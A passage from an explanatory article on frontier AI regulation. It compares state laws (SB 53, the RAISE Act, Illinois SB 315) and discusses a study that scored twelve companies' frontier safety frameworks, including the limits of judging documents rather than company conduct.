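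SB 53 leaves the quality of the assessment almost entirely to the developer. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside evaluators, but it can comply while giving them little to do. The law sets no minimum standard of evidence and no probability of catastrophe above which a release becomes unlawful.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois lawmakers went further in SB 315. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the section of SB 315 on frameworks. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its framework,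 but not that the framework was adequate.

Three major proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Scoring the companies' rules

Lawmakers rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so the content of those frameworks matters. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

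The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice in the twelve documents for each criterion would have scored 52%, so almost half of the marks were for things that no company had fully written down. Nearly all the companies shared the same main weaknesses. They did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way of looking for risks that nobody had listed.

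Some of the low marks reflect a view that risk should be quantified. Murray also builds quantified risk models, and an assessor who distrusts numerical probabilities for loss of control would deduct less for leaving them out. The other two weaknesses are harder to excuse, because a developer can set a stopping point and search for new hazards without estimating a probability. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the scoring, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in one of its revisions.

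The larger limitation is that the researchers scored companies' documents, not their conduct. A company could quickly raise its score by adding a numerical limit that nobody there knows how to measure, while another could get no credit for careful work that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic's framework would have earned the same score whether or not its biological filters ran on every platform, and somebody had to look at the logs to find out whether they did.
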